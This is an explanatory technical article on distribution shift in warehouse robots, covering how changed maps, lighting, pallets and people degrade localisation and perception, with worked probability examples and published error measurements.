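# Distribution shift and generalisation failures in warehouse and logistics robots

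## Warehouse robots and the meaning of distribution shift

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a driverless vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse or factory, navigating with onboard sensors and a map. Before it starts work, engineers train its vision models on collected images, tune its motion planner and drive it around the building to make the map. The building then changes as shelving moves, lamps fail and a new customer's goods arrive in shiny wrapping. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions a system learned from and the conditions in which it is used. A generalisation failure is the wrong or degraded behaviour that can follow.

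Only some parts of a warehouse robot learn from data, so it helps to follow the whole robot through one job before making these definitions more precise.

### One transport mission

Suppose a packing station needs a cart of bottled water from a storage lane 80 metres away. The job begins as an order in the warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock and customer orders. A technology roadmap from MIT, written around an imaginary robot company, describes the usual flow, in which an order triggers picking, robots bring the goods to a worker, and inventory software tracks the stock at unloading, picking and loading. The warehouse management system processes the order by applying ordinary hand-written logic to its records. This can still go wrong, for instance if a record lists the water in the wrong lane.

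Fleet software then assigns the job to a robot. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) describes one commercial product, MiRFleet, which manages up to 100 robots, assigns jobs based on the robots' position and availability, and controls traffic in critical zones. A user with basic programming skills sets the priorities. MiRFleet therefore also relies on rules, but some traffic software is learned. Amazon coordinates its robots with an AI model called DeepFleet, which the company says cuts travel time by 10%, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

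The robot receives its assignment as a message. In a fleet that mixes makes, the message may follow VDA 5050, a hand-written interface from the German car industry association, VDA. KIT's IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work on it, explains in *What is the VDA 5050?* that the interface standardises the content of orders to robots and feedback from them. The specification for version 3.0 (VDA, 2025) describes an order as nodes (points to reach) and edges (the stretches between them), and sets out how a robot downloads a map from a map server.

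The robot then plans its route. The user guide for the MiR250, made by Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR, 2020), divides the robot's navigation system into a global planner, a local planner, obstacle detection, localisation and motor control. The global planner searches the map for the best path to the goal that keeps clear of walls. Two common search methods are Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start in order of distance, and A*, which reduces the search by adding an estimate of the distance still to go. The algorithm is hand-written and takes nearly all its input from the map. According to MiR's technical manual, the robot computes this path only at the start of a move or after failing to reach the goal.

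While it drives, the robot continually estimates its position and heading, a task called localisation. Keith and La name SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) as a common method. The software builds a map from features of the surroundings and maintains a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions. In many installations, an operator drives the robot around once and saves the resulting map. From then on, the robot uses a hand-written procedure to match its laser readings to this map, which records the building as it was on the day the map was made.

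Obstacle detection mixes the two kinds of engineering more thoroughly. A safety laser scanner measures only distance. Keith and La cite a model with a 270-degree field of view and a response time of 67 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 10 centimetres. Engineers program a protective field around the robot, and the robot brakes for any object inside it. Cameras cover what the laser's flat scanning plane misses, and a trained model commonly sorts the obstacles in their images into classes such as person, cart or pallet. Keith and La explain that without such techniques a robot would react to every obstacle in the same way, which is impractical where obstacles keep changing and moving.

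The local planner steers around obstacles missing from the map while trying to stay on the global path. Many local planners use only geometry. An artificial potential field, for example, treats the goal as an attracting force and each obstacle as a repelling one, and the robot follows the sum. A vector field histogram groups obstacle readings by direction and picks a gap wide enough for the robot. Researchers also train local planners with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Below the planner, the motor controller turns the desired motion into wheel speeds, usually with hand-written formulas whose constants suit a particular wheel size, load and floor grip.

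At the packing station, the robot must line up within a small tolerance for the cart to transfer. Some sites add a physical aid for these last centimetres. Omron, for example, sells a sensor and magnetic floor tape that its AMRs can use to align themselves. The robot then reports completion, and the warehouse management system updates the stock record.

### AMRs, AGVs and the size of the fleets

Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) are the older technology and follow fixed routes or markers for the whole journey. The MIT roadmap traces their guidance from buried wires in the 1950s through magnetic tape and optical strips to lasers. When a pallet blocks its route, a simple AGV stops and waits, whereas an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) can plan a way round. However, an AMR depends on far more of its surroundings, so more kinds of change can disrupt it. AGVs are also vulnerable, because markers wear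 out and reflectors get damaged.

The two categories overlap in practice, as Omron's tape shows. Shared standards have only recently adapted to the newer kind of vehicle. VDA (2026) described version 3.0 of VDA 5050, released in April 2026, as the first to take account of key characteristics of freely navigating robots.

Amazon's count of over one million robots in its fulfilment centres is a ceiling on its fleet of autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), and probably a very high one. Chief executive Andy Jassy gave the figure in his 2026 letter to shareholders, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) repeated it in October. It covers stowing, picking and sorting as well as transport, so it includes robot arms. Many of the wheeled machines are not AMRs in the strict sense either. Amazon explains in a guide to its robots that its Hercules and Titan units, which carry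 shelving to workers, read barcodes on the floor in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Amazon calls a different model, Proteus, its first fully autonomous mobile robot, and Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* (2026) put Proteus at 25 US sites in June 2026.

### Two distributions

Learning methods rest on the assumption that training data and later data come from the same distribution, as Paudel (2022) points out in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, a survey of the problem in robotics. To state the assumption exactly, let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the right answer for it, such as the label "pallet". The training examples come from a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of image and label turns up. The working robot meets combinations from P_deploy(x, y).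 Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y).

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition, with P_test in place of P_deploy. Distribution shift does harm because training picks a model f whose average error is low under P_train. This keeps the model's average error under P_deploy low only so far as the two distributions agree.

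A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(y | x)P(x) and as P(x | y)P(y), and each standard type of shift is a change in one of these factors.

**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y | x), does not. For example, an engineer trains a pallet detector on images from the day shift, and the warehouse then adds a night shift under dimmed lamps. The correct labels for pallets stay the same, but the detector was trained on few or no images that dark.

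**Prior shift**, which Sinha and colleagues call label shift, changes P(y) but not P(x | y). Each class of object looks the same as before, but the classes appear in new proportions. In an invented example, people make up 10% of the obstacles in the training data and carts the other 90%. A blurred upright shape appears in 60% of images of people and 10% of images of carts, so 6% of all images show a person with that shape and 9% show a cart with it. The shape is therefore a person only 40% of the time, and a model that picks the likelier class correctly learns to label it "cart". In December, temporary staff fill the aisles and people become 40% of obstacles. The shape is now a person 80% of the time (24% of images against 6% for carts), but the model still labels it "cart".

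In **concept shift**, the correct output for the same input changes. Suppose a site manager turns a marked parking bay into a staff walkway but leaves the yellow lines in place. A model trained to label the bay as a permitted stopping place is now wrong, even though the bay looks the same as it did in the training images. Sinha and colleagues note that such shifts can arise when important unobserved features change. Here, that feature is the manager's decision. Training on more images with the old labels would reinforce the error.

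The categories overlap a little. In the December example, the probability that a blurred shape is a person rose from 40% to 80%, so P(y | x) changed as well. It is still prior shift because the change in the mix explains the whole difference, without any change in how people or carts look. Several kinds of shift can also happen together. A new customer may bring new packaging, a busier floor and new rules about where to stop in the same week.

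Shifts differ in their timing too, and the timing affects what a warehouse can do about them:

- A *sudden* shift has a date. Contractors replace the racking over a weekend, and staff can compare Friday's performance with Monday's.
- A *gradual* shift has no such date. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose slowly degrading actuators make a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate. The warehouse equivalent is a worn wheel, with which the same motor command moves the robot slightly less far each month.
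- A *seasonal* shift comes back. Low winter sun through the dock doors or the December rush will return next year, so an engineer who retrains on recent data alone may throw away exactly the examples that the robot will need again.
- A *site-to-site* shift happens when a robot or its software moves to another building. It is large, but people know about it in advance and can collect data at the new site before work starts. Jassy wrote that Amazon will explore building robotics for other companies, which would take systems that grew up in its own buildings into many others.

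### When a rule or a map goes out of date

Strictly, the formula applies only to components with training data. A route planner has no P_train, but it does rely on assumptions, and when one of them stops holding, the resulting failure is hard to distinguish from a learned model's.

If a warehouse is mapped while a row of pallets stands across a loading bay, the mapping software marks the cells they cover as occupied, because laser readings from stacked pallets look much like those from a wall. After the pallets leave, the global planner continues to route every robot around the empty space, because it treats occupied cells as permanent structure. The planner correctly finds the shortest path on its map, but the map is out of date. When a new stack stands on floor that the map shows as free, the local planner has to handle it, and can steer the robot around the stack if there is room to pass.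 If the stack blocks the whole aisle, a MiR-style planner computes another route only after the robot has failed to reach its goal.

Rules also rely on assumptions about demand. Under the traditional charging policy that Keith and La describe, a robot with a low battery heads for the charger regardless of where it is, the current schedule or how many orders are waiting. This works while demand is steady, but during a surge too many robots can end up charging at once. Keith and La report that Mu and colleagues replaced such rules with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which fulfilled about 5% more orders and left a much smaller backlog. The trained policy presumably depends on the order patterns in its training data, where assumptions about demand are harder to read than in a line of code.

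For these reasons, it makes sense to use "distribution shift" for any difference between the conditions in which engineers trained, tuned or mapped a system and the conditions in which it operates. This wider usage fits warehouse robots better, although it is somewhat less mathematically precise, since nobody can write down P_train for a charging rule.

### The operational design domain

One response is to write down the robot's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as lighting, speed, floor surface and the presence of people. For example, Amazon stated in June 2026 that the original Proteus operates in dock areas, around people, and moves carts of close to 400 kilograms. Its successor is meant to work anywhere in a site where items need moving. It was then on trial in Amazon's laboratories, with European deployment planned for the first half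 of 2027. A good record in the docks is only partial evidence that the robot will work well in the new areas, which have different traffic, floors and obstacles.

Hercules and Titan illustrate the opposite strategy, in which designers narrow the conditions a robot faces instead of preparing it for a wide range of them. The robots work on a closed floor that keeps most people out, and printed markers give every robot the same landmarks.

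A robot's operational design domain is separate from its training distribution. A manufacturer might approve a robot for all normal indoor lighting even though nearly all its training images came from brightly lit halls. An image from a dim corner would then be inside the approved domain but out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data the model was trained on.

### Faults with other causes

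Many robot stoppages have nothing to do with distribution shift. A battery can go flat, the wireless network can drop out, or a cable can work loose. These failures can happen on an ordinary day in the building where the engineers tuned the robot, without any model or map error.

Incident records rarely show which kind of fault stopped a robot. A typical entry might give a time, a place, an error code and the action that got the robot moving again. "Stopped in aisle 6, restarted by hand" could describe a failing sensor, an outdated map or a reflective load that the vision model misread. One problem can also cause another. A robot that spends the week driving around pallets that left on Monday travels further and drains its battery sooner, so the log shows a flat battery when the underlying cause was an outdated map. Similarly, new steel racking can weaken the wireless signal and cause a network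 fault. An investigator needs the sensor data from the minutes before the stop, plus the map or training data for comparison, to tell these causes apart. Often the warehouse has the log and the manufacturer has the training data. A count of stoppages therefore gives very little idea of how common distribution shift is.

### Novel inputs and failures

An unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. Suppose a warehouse hires forklifts in a colour absent from the training images. The vision model may label one as a cart, but the laser scanner still measures the same distance to it, and the robot brakes in time. Whether the wrong label matters depends on how the rest of the software uses it. If the local planner keeps the robot farther from people than from carts, labelling a person as a cart is dangerous, while confusing two kinds of crate changes nothing. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues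 want engineers to judge the competence of the whole robot, and they suggest measuring a model's errors by their effect on the task, such as how well a drone lands.

A model can also fail when the training and working distributions are identical. Sinha and colleagues observe that it may still predict poorly on rare inputs, because a finite data set contains few of them. If one frame in 10,000 shows a person crouching behind a cart (these numbers are again invented), a training set of 50,000 frames contains about five examples. Fifty robots, each processing one frame per second over a 16-hour day, will encounter nearly 300 such frames a day.

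A model can also fail on inputs that are not rare. Before December, "cart" was the best single answer the image allowed for the blurred upright shape, but the shape was a person 40% of the time. The model was therefore wrong that often on a shape it had seen throughout its training. An alarm that detects only unfamiliar inputs would miss these errors, though it would go off for the harmless forklift.

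## Localisation when the building no longer matches the map

A warehouse robot can misjudge its position even when every object around it is familiar. If staff have rearranged the pallets along an aisle since an operator made the map, the localisation software may place the robot one rack bay from its true position, even though every laser beam still hits an ordinary pallet at an ordinary distance. The global planner then starts its route from the wrong point, and the robot may line up with the wrong load.

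The risk depends on how much information the software already has about the robot's position. In pose tracking, it starts from a good recent estimate and only has to correct small errors. In global localisation, it has to find the robot anywhere on the map, for example after a restart. The hardest case is the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone lifts the robot and puts it down elsewhere.

### Monte Carlo localisation

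Monte Carlo localisation, a kind of particle filter, represents the robot's uncertain position as a cloud of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a complete pose (two coordinates and a heading) with a weight attached. Vega Torres, Braun and Borrmann (2023), in *Occupancy Grid Map to Pose Graph-based Map*, state the goal as finding the pose with the highest probability given the current measurements and the map. The software scatters the first particles around the places where the robot might be and then repeats three steps:

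1. *Predict.* It moves every particle by the distance and turn that the wheels report, plus a small random amount to allow for slipping. The cloud travels with the robot and spreads out a little.
2. *Weight.* For each particle, it works out from the map what the laser ought to measure from that pose, and compares this with the actual scan. The particle's weight is proportional to p(scan | pose, map).
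3. *Resample.* It draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing heavier particles more often. Good guesses multiply and poor ones die out.

Wheel measurements drift, so only the second step keeps the robot's estimated position aligned with the building. That step assumes the map is correct. Practical versions allow for some unexpected readings, such as when a person blocks a beam, but they have no general way to represent an outdated map. The most common version is Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (AMCL), an open-source package that uses more particles when the position is uncertain and fewer when it is not.

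A scan contains many beams. The usual shortcut treats them as independent once the pose and map are fixed, so that their probabilities multiply:

p(scan | pose, map) = p(beam 1 | pose, map) × p(beam 2 | pose, map) × …

For example, a robot might restart in front of one of two neighbouring rack bays, with both equally likely. Most beams hit structure that looks the same from either bay, but ten hit something distinctive, and each of those readings is twice as likely from the true bay as from its neighbour. Together they give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the true bay. If staff then move the pallets, six of the ten beams might favour the wrong bay by 2 to 1, while four still favour the true one by the same ratio. The odds become 2⁶ to 2⁴, or 4 to 1, in favour of the wrong bay, and after resampling about 80% of the particles sit there.

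Repeating the scan makes the error worse. If the robot stands still and the filter treats five identical scans as independent evidence, the odds against the true bay reach 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. In a cloud of 1,000 particles, that leaves about one at the true bay. If that particle is lost, resampling cannot restore it, because it only copies existing particles. AMCL normally waits until the robot has moved a set distance before using another scan, and engineers can configure it to add a few random particles in case the correct ones are lost.

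Treating the beams as independent is also partly responsible for the error. If all six misleading beams hit the same relocated stack, they are one piece of evidence counted six times. Counting the stack once would give odds of 2⁴ to 2, or 8 to 1, in favour of the true position.

A robot that was already tracking its position has some protection against the misleading scan. If wheel motion makes the correct bay 100 times more likely than the neighbouring one before the scan, the correct bay is still 25 times more likely afterwards.

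### Scan matching

Scan matching looks for one best pose directly. Starting from a guess, the software shifts and turns the scan until it fits the map as closely as possible. In the widely used Iterative Closest Point method, it pairs each scan point with a nearby point on the map, computes the movement that brings the pairs together, and then forms new pairs from the improved position. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *SuperLoc*, a laser localisation system for difficult places such as caves and corridors, write the remaining error as

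E = Σ ((R pᵢ + t − qᵢ) · nᵢ)²

where pᵢ is a scan point, qᵢ is its partner on the map, nᵢ is the direction at right angles to the mapped surface, and R and t are the rotation and shift to be found. Each term is the squared distance between a scan point and the surface it should lie on.

Minimising squared error averages conflicting measurements. Suppose ten scan points face the robot at the end of an aisle (the numbers are again illustrative). Four lie on a wall and six on pallets that someone has pushed back by 30 centimetres. The shift with the smallest total squared error is the average, 18 centimetres, which fits neither the wall nor the pallets. Many systems limit the influence of badly fitting points, which works well when only a minority of the surfaces have moved. Here the moved points are the majority, so the system could discount the points on the wall instead.

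Graph-based localisation builds on scan matching. Programs such as Google's Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox keep a recent history of poses, link them to one another through wheel motion and to pieces of the map through scan matches, and then find the poses that best fit all the links. Several good matches can outweigh a bad one, but a wrong link that the program accepts biases the estimate of every pose connected to it.

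### Pallets, racks, aisles and corridors

Moved pallets give both particle filters and scan matchers false evidence, but the main problem with empty racks is the loss of correct evidence. Beams pass between the uprights of an empty rack and reach the next row, so the readings are longer than the map predicts and a particle at the correct pose loses weight. A scan matcher pairs the distant points with the closest mapped surface. The uprights are still there, but they repeat at regular intervals, so a position that is wrong by exactly one bay may fit almost as well as the right one.

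Repeated aisles make localisation harder even when the map is perfect. After a restart, a particle filter's particles split into clusters, one for each look-alike aisle, and random resampling can eliminate the correct cluster before the robot reaches a distinctive feature. A scan matcher keeps only one position estimate at a time, so if it starts in the wrong aisle, it can settle there with an excellent fit.

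A long featureless corridor removes evidence of the robot's position only along its length. In the error formula, every nᵢ on the side walls points across the corridor, so for a shift t along it, t · nᵢ is zero and E stays the same. Particles spread out lengthways for the same reason. Until a doorway or corner comes into view, the wheels provide the only measure of distance travelled.

### Measured errors in changed buildings

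The most relevant measurements come from *POV-SLAM* (2023), for which Qian, Chatrath and colleagues repeatedly recorded a working 100-by-80-metre plant belonging to the robot maker Clearpath Robotics over four months in 2022, as forklifts, pallets and boxes changed place. Their vehicle carried two depth cameras, a 128-beam laser scanner and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. To establish the vehicle's true route, they surveyed the building to centimetre accuracy and aligned the laser scans with the survey. They released the recordings as an extension of TorWIC, an earlier public dataset.

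The test joined two drives along the same cluttered route, recorded four months apart, so that the software began the second drive with a map from the first. ORB-SLAM3, an established camera-based system that assumes a static world, had an average position error of 0.14 metres on the first drive and 0.89 metres on the second, with a worst error of 1.55 metres. It had matched new images to objects that had moved. POV-SLAM, which allows for moved objects, had average errors of 0.26 metres on the first drive and 0.46 metres on the second, where its worst error was 0.98 metres.

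POV-SLAM therefore had nearly twice its rival's error before the changes and about half its rival's error afterwards. Even the lower error is too large for docking with a cart. However, the test covered a single route and both systems ran without wheel or inertial data, so the numbers may overstate the error of a typical laser-guided autonomous mobile robot.

Vega Torres and colleagues tested laser methods the same year, in a simulated office building. Their maps came from a building information model (BIM), the digital design model that architects and contractors share, which shows walls but no furniture. A simulated robot drove at about 1 metre per second through an empty version of the office, a furnished version based on laser scans of a real one, and a "disaster" version full of debris. They ran each scene with and without walking people, and averaged the particle filters over 30 runs.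 The position errors for three of the four methods, in centimetres, were:

| Method | Empty | Furnished | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMCL | 8.5 | 33.7 | 65.1 (with people) |
| SLAM Toolbox | 3.7 | 28.7 | 37.8 |
| Cartographer | 4.0 | 7.2 | failed |

Cartographer was by far the best method in the furnished office, but in the disaster scene it always made wrong matches, even when the researchers supplied an approximate starting position. Vega Torres and colleagues suggest that using a history of scans helps under moderate change, while a particle filter is somewhat robust in very ambiguous surroundings because it relies on the latest scan. Good results after a modest change are therefore a poor guide to results after a large one. Global localisation was harder still. AMCL never located the robot in the furnished office without people, and every method tested on this task failed in the disaster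 scene.

*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, July 2026) compares AMCL with the researchers' own method on a small physical robot, an iRobot Create 3. The robot drove five laps each of a laboratory of about 20 square metres, an office floor of 600 and an apartment of 70. The laboratory and office maps were a month old and the apartment map a few days old, and people had moved furniture since they were made. The researchers measured the robot's errors at three known points per lap. AMCL's average heading error was about 9 degrees in the laboratory, 25 on the office floor and 11 in the apartment, compared with roughly 2, 5 and 1 degrees for their own method. A 25-degree error puts a robot about 40 centimetres off course after one metre of driving.

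The researchers also picked the robot up and set it down in ten new positions at each site, with people nearby and some furniture moved. AMCL recovered its position in 7 of 10 trials in the laboratory, 2 of 10 in the apartment and none on the office floor, and its successful recoveries took nearly a minute on average. The new method recovered all 30 times, in under a second in the laboratory and within about 16 seconds on average elsewhere.

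Bilevich and colleagues' method uses only 16 distance readings at a time. It divides the space of possible poses into boxes, discards any box that fits too few readings, subdivides the rest, and then uses wheel motion to choose among the remaining candidates. To allow for moved objects, it requires only 80% of readings to fit the map near a wall and 70% elsewhere. The researchers chose those thresholds after recording a laboratory for a month and a kitchenette for a week. A warehouse may be much less stable. In the worked example, where four of ten beams fit the true bay and six fit its neighbour, the rule would reject both. The researchers acknowledge that their robot can temporarily lose its position among many moving obstacles, but an empty list of candidates is at least easier to notice than a wrong position reported with high confidence.

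The new method's developers ran this comparison at three sites, all far smaller than a warehouse. It is still good evidence that AMCL's global search can fail when the map is only a month old, but weaker evidence of how the new method would perform among warehouse racks.

### Keeping the map up to date

The obvious remedy is lifelong mapping, in which robots revise the map as they work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Lifelong Localization and Mapping in Changing Environment*, tried it on a cleaning robot in a Beijing supermarket for more than a month. The original map covered over 10,000 square metres. To measure how far it had aged, they counted the map cells that had appeared (r), disappeared (g) and stayed the same (b), and calculated

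change rate = ½(r + g) / (½(r + g) + b).

The factor of one half stops a moved object from counting twice, at its old position and again at its new one. After a month, the change rate was 51.62%.

Their system stores the map as many overlapping pieces, called submaps. As the robot drives through a known area, it builds new submaps, and the software deletes an old one once the new ones cover enough of it. The researchers compared this with Cartographer's method on a fixed map, over 25 recorded runs. They used a score for how well scans fitted the map, and the software accepted individual matches scoring at least 0.5. In the first nine runs, average scores on both maps were around 0.7. From the seventeenth run on, the fixed map never averaged above 0.44 and often produced no score, while the updated map stayed above 0.5 in seven of nine runs.

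Updating the map has its own weakness, because the robot needs to know where it is to draw the map correctly. If its position estimate is 20 centimetres off along an aisle when it records a new submap, the software stores every rack in that submap 20 centimetres from its true position. On the next visit the scan matches the submap well, so the error doesn't show in the matching score. But a docking point that an engineer entered in the original coordinates is now 20 centimetres off. Zhao and colleagues warn that wrong matches can lead to catastrophic failures when the software later adjusts the whole map. Their system also replaces old submaps without first checking what has changed, which saves computing time but leaves little chance to catch a bad update. They add that it cannot yet cope with a sudden drastic change, because the new scans then have nothing valid to match.

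A second risk is that temporary objects get added to the map. A line of carts waiting for collection can be recorded as a wall, much like the pallets left across a loading bay on mapping day. Waiting for several visits before accepting a change reduces this risk, but the robot then keeps using the old map for longer after a real change.

### Modelling what can move

Another approach is to let the software doubt individual objects. POV-SLAM keeps a value v for each mapped object, an estimate of the probability that it has not moved. In simplified form, it scores the distance e between where a point on the object should be and where the camera sees it as

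p(e) = v × N(e) + (1 − v) × U(e).

N is a bell curve centred on zero, used for an object that has stayed put, and U is a flat distribution, used for an object that could now be anywhere. The software alternates between estimating the robot's pose and revising v, so an object that fits badly gradually loses influence on the pose estimate.

In a simple simulation with six moved objects and four unchanged ones, POV-SLAM identified all six and corrected the robot's position. It succeeded because the six objects had not all moved in the same way. Qian and colleagues note that if all six had shifted by the same distance in the same direction, the software would have treated them as fixed and the other four as moved. They do not regard this as a concern, since the measurements alone cannot distinguish the two possibilities. Their reasoning is statistically sound, but the case matters in a warehouse,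 where a crew may well shift a whole row of pallets one bay along.

Ignoring everything movable can make localisation worse. Qian and colleagues tested their own version of this method in a simulated scene of 17 boxes, six of which moved. Even when they told the software which boxes would move, its average error was 0.41 metres, compared with 0.14 for ORB-SLAM3 and 0.10 for POV-SLAM, because too little of the scene remained for the robot to locate itself. They left the method out of the plant test because pallets and boxes filled so much of the view.

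In *Probabilistic Object Maps for Long-Term Robot Localization*, Adkins, Chen and Biswas (2021) mapped how likely an object of a given type is to stand at each place, and penalised any estimated route that would put the observed objects in unlikely positions. Such a map can stay useful when the individual objects change, as cars do in a car park. In tests on recorded road drives, they deliberately made some of the maps wrong. On one drive, the error was 27 metres with laser tracking alone, under 2 metres with a map in which half the objects were correct, and 29 metres when none were. Where the software detected few objects, the method could not correct the drift, and one drive kept an error of over 1,300 metres.

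Warehouses were part of the motivation for this work, but the tests took place on roads and in a car park. Racks add a difficulty because every bay is a likely place for a pallet. A map of likely pallet positions would probably help a robot stay in the aisle but not help it work out which bay it had reached.

### Floors, markers and added sensors

A camera facing the floor from under the robot sees little of the changing scenery. Brömmel, Brämer and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Localization Using a Learned Keypoint Detector and Descriptor*, laid an industrial floor containing random coloured granules and trained a neural network to recognise the local patterns. In a 144-square-metre laboratory area, the system correctly found the robot's position in 75.7% of images, with an average error of 2 centimetres. It didn't need to know an earlier position, which is an advantage after a restart.

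The system gave an answer in 78.0% of images, and roughly 3% of those answers were wrong, which the evaluation defined as more than 10 centimetres or 20 degrees out. Each image took about a second to process, and motion blur limited the robot to 0.3 metres per second in the evaluation. A warehouse would also have to install the floor and keep it clean enough to read. Tyre marks, spilled liquid or a patch of new flooring would each create another mismatch with the map.

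Fixed markers are a simpler way to localise. Amazon's shelf-carrying robots already read barcodes on the floor, and a robot that reads one correctly gets an unambiguous position. Brömmel and colleagues note that robots that leave set paths need a dense mesh of these codes. Markers wear out and dirt can cover them, but software can usually detect a missing marker easily. A marker on a rack that someone later moves is more dangerous, because it gives the robot a precise but wrong position.

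More sensors can help if they fail for different reasons. *MIL-LC* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a laser scanner with inertial sensors and magnetometers. Steel bars, pipes and cables distort the magnetic field inside a building, giving each place a partly distinctive pattern. Scan matching starts from the magnetic estimate, so the system can distinguish places with the same geometry. The paper also notes that inertial sensors drift, cameras work less well in changing light, and obstacles disturb ultra-wideband radio positioning. However, warehouse racks are often steel, so installing new ones may make the laser and magnetic maps outdated at the same time, and both sensors would then fail together.

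### Detecting that the robot is lost

General out-of-distribution scores measure how unusual an input is. In localisation, a robot can make a more specific check by comparing its scan with the one expected from its map and estimated pose.

The simplest check is a threshold on the matching score, like the 0.5 in the supermarket, but it can reject a correct position estimate. In two of the 25 runs, crowds of pedestrians kept the score so low that even the system with the updated map failed to start. Particle spread is another common signal, and Vega Torres and colleagues propose switching from a particle filter to a graph-based method once the spread is small enough. But particles can also cluster tightly around the wrong position. In the worked example, five repeated scans would produce a very tight cloud at the wrong bay.

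A scan misalignment classifier combines several such clues. Engineers train it on scans with known poses and on copies they have shifted or rotated slightly to create wrong alignments. It learns to tell the two apart from measures such as the typical distance between scan points and mapped surfaces, the share of scan points that match nothing on the map, and how sharply walls line up when the scan is laid over the map. It can detect a pose error of 20 centimetres or a few degrees, often before the robot makes a visible mistake. If all the training scans come from an unchanged building, however, the classifier may raise an alarm at the correct pose after staff rearrange the pallets, and it may accept a pose that is wrong by exactly one rack bay.

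Degeneracy detection looks for missing evidence, as in the featureless corridor. Older methods examine the alignment calculation while it runs or after it finishes, and need different thresholds in different places. SuperLoc checks beforehand. It assigns each matched point to whichever of six directions of movement that point constrains best (three shifts and three rotations), and computes for each direction

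confidence = 6 × points for that direction / all points.

If 600 matched points are spread evenly, each direction has 100 points and a confidence of 1. If only 15 points constrain forward movement, the confidence for that direction is 0.15. In the SuperLoc experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that a value below 0.2 usually meant trouble in that direction. The system then gives more weight to another source of motion estimates for that direction and continues to rely on the laser for the others.

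On the first of two long corridor test routes, 3.6% of the points in SuperLoc's map lay more than 10 centimetres from the surveyed ground truth, compared with 27.8% for the better of two rival systems. On the second route, the figures were 24.0% and 42.5%. Detecting the problem helped, but the result still depended on the quality of the substitute motion estimate, which is poor for a robot whose wheels slip.

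Degeneracy detection also doesn't check whether the map is right. A row of moved pallets at the end of an aisle has plenty of surfaces facing the robot, so confidence in forward movement is high even though those surfaces pull the position estimate to the wrong place. Confidence is also high when the robot mistakes one aisle for an identical one. To catch these errors, the software needs information from outside the scan, such as the distance measured by the wheels since the last floor marker.

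## Perception of unfamiliar objects, surfaces, lighting and people

A robot that knows where it is must still detect whether the floor ahead is clear. Sometimes its sensors miss an object, for example when a laser beam passes under a load that sticks out from a shelf. In other cases the sensors record the object well enough, but a trained model mislabels it because the training images contained nothing similar. The two problems need different fixes, because extra training images can't help when the sensor received no signal from the object.

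### From sensor readings to "obstacle", "person" or "free floor"

A flat laser scan needs little interpretation. Each beam gives an angle and a distance, which the software converts into a point on a grid around the robot. The software then marks the cell at that point as occupied and the cells between it and the robot as free.

A 3D lidar, which scans at several heights, and a depth camera, which measures a distance for every pixel, both record many points on the floor, which must be separated from points on obstacles. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) describes a cleaning machine that fits a flat plane to the floor and treats anything that rises clearly above it as an obstacle. With a camera facing the floor, the machine could detect objects as small as 2 centimetres from up to 1.3 metres away.

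A robot can avoid an object without identifying it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that a road vehicle needs only an accurate distance and the line it must not cross to avoid a collision. The outdoor forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) uses a similar approach. Its software groups lidar points into clusters, predicts where each cluster will move, and stops the forklift if one is on a collision course.

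A robot needs trained models to recognise a person. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a warehouse robot can do this with one ordinary camera. A detector draws a box around the person, and a second network finds body points within the box, such as the nose, ears and neck. These points have no real-world scale, so the software scales each part of the body to an average human length, such as 45 centimetres for the shoulders. It then calculates where the head must be for the points to line up with the image. The researchers tested the system only in simulation, with one virtual worker.

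When software estimates distance from average body lengths, a person 10% smaller than average will seem about 11% farther away than they are. A depth camera measures distance directly, but the software still has to choose the right pixels. Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*, found that a simple method of reading depth inside the bounding box around a person can give the wrong distance when most of the pixels belong to something in front of or behind the person.

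Finally, the software combines the results by labelling occupied cells that match a person's box "person", other occupied cells "obstacle", and the rest of the observed area "free floor". The last label is the least certain because a flat laser shows only that nothing blocked its beam at one height.

### What the sensors miss

A safety scanner whose beam travels 20 centimetres above the floor would miss a forklift's lowered tines at 8 centimetres and a load overhanging a shelf at 60 centimetres. The scanner would correctly measure empty space at beam height, but the robot could still hit the tines or the load. *Using multiple sensors for autonomous mobile robot navigation* (2020) gives the example of a table, whose legs appear in a flat scan but whose much larger top does not. The robot's designers tilted the scanner up and down to cover the full height.

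A 3D lidar on top of the robot has a blind spot close to the floor. If it sits 1 metre up and its lowest beam points 15 degrees downwards, that beam reaches the floor 1 / tan 15° = 3.7 metres away. A box 20 centimetres tall drops out of view when it is closer than about 3 metres. Several of the commercial robots that Keith and La list carry depth cameras as well as lasers, and one has separate sensors for low obstacles.

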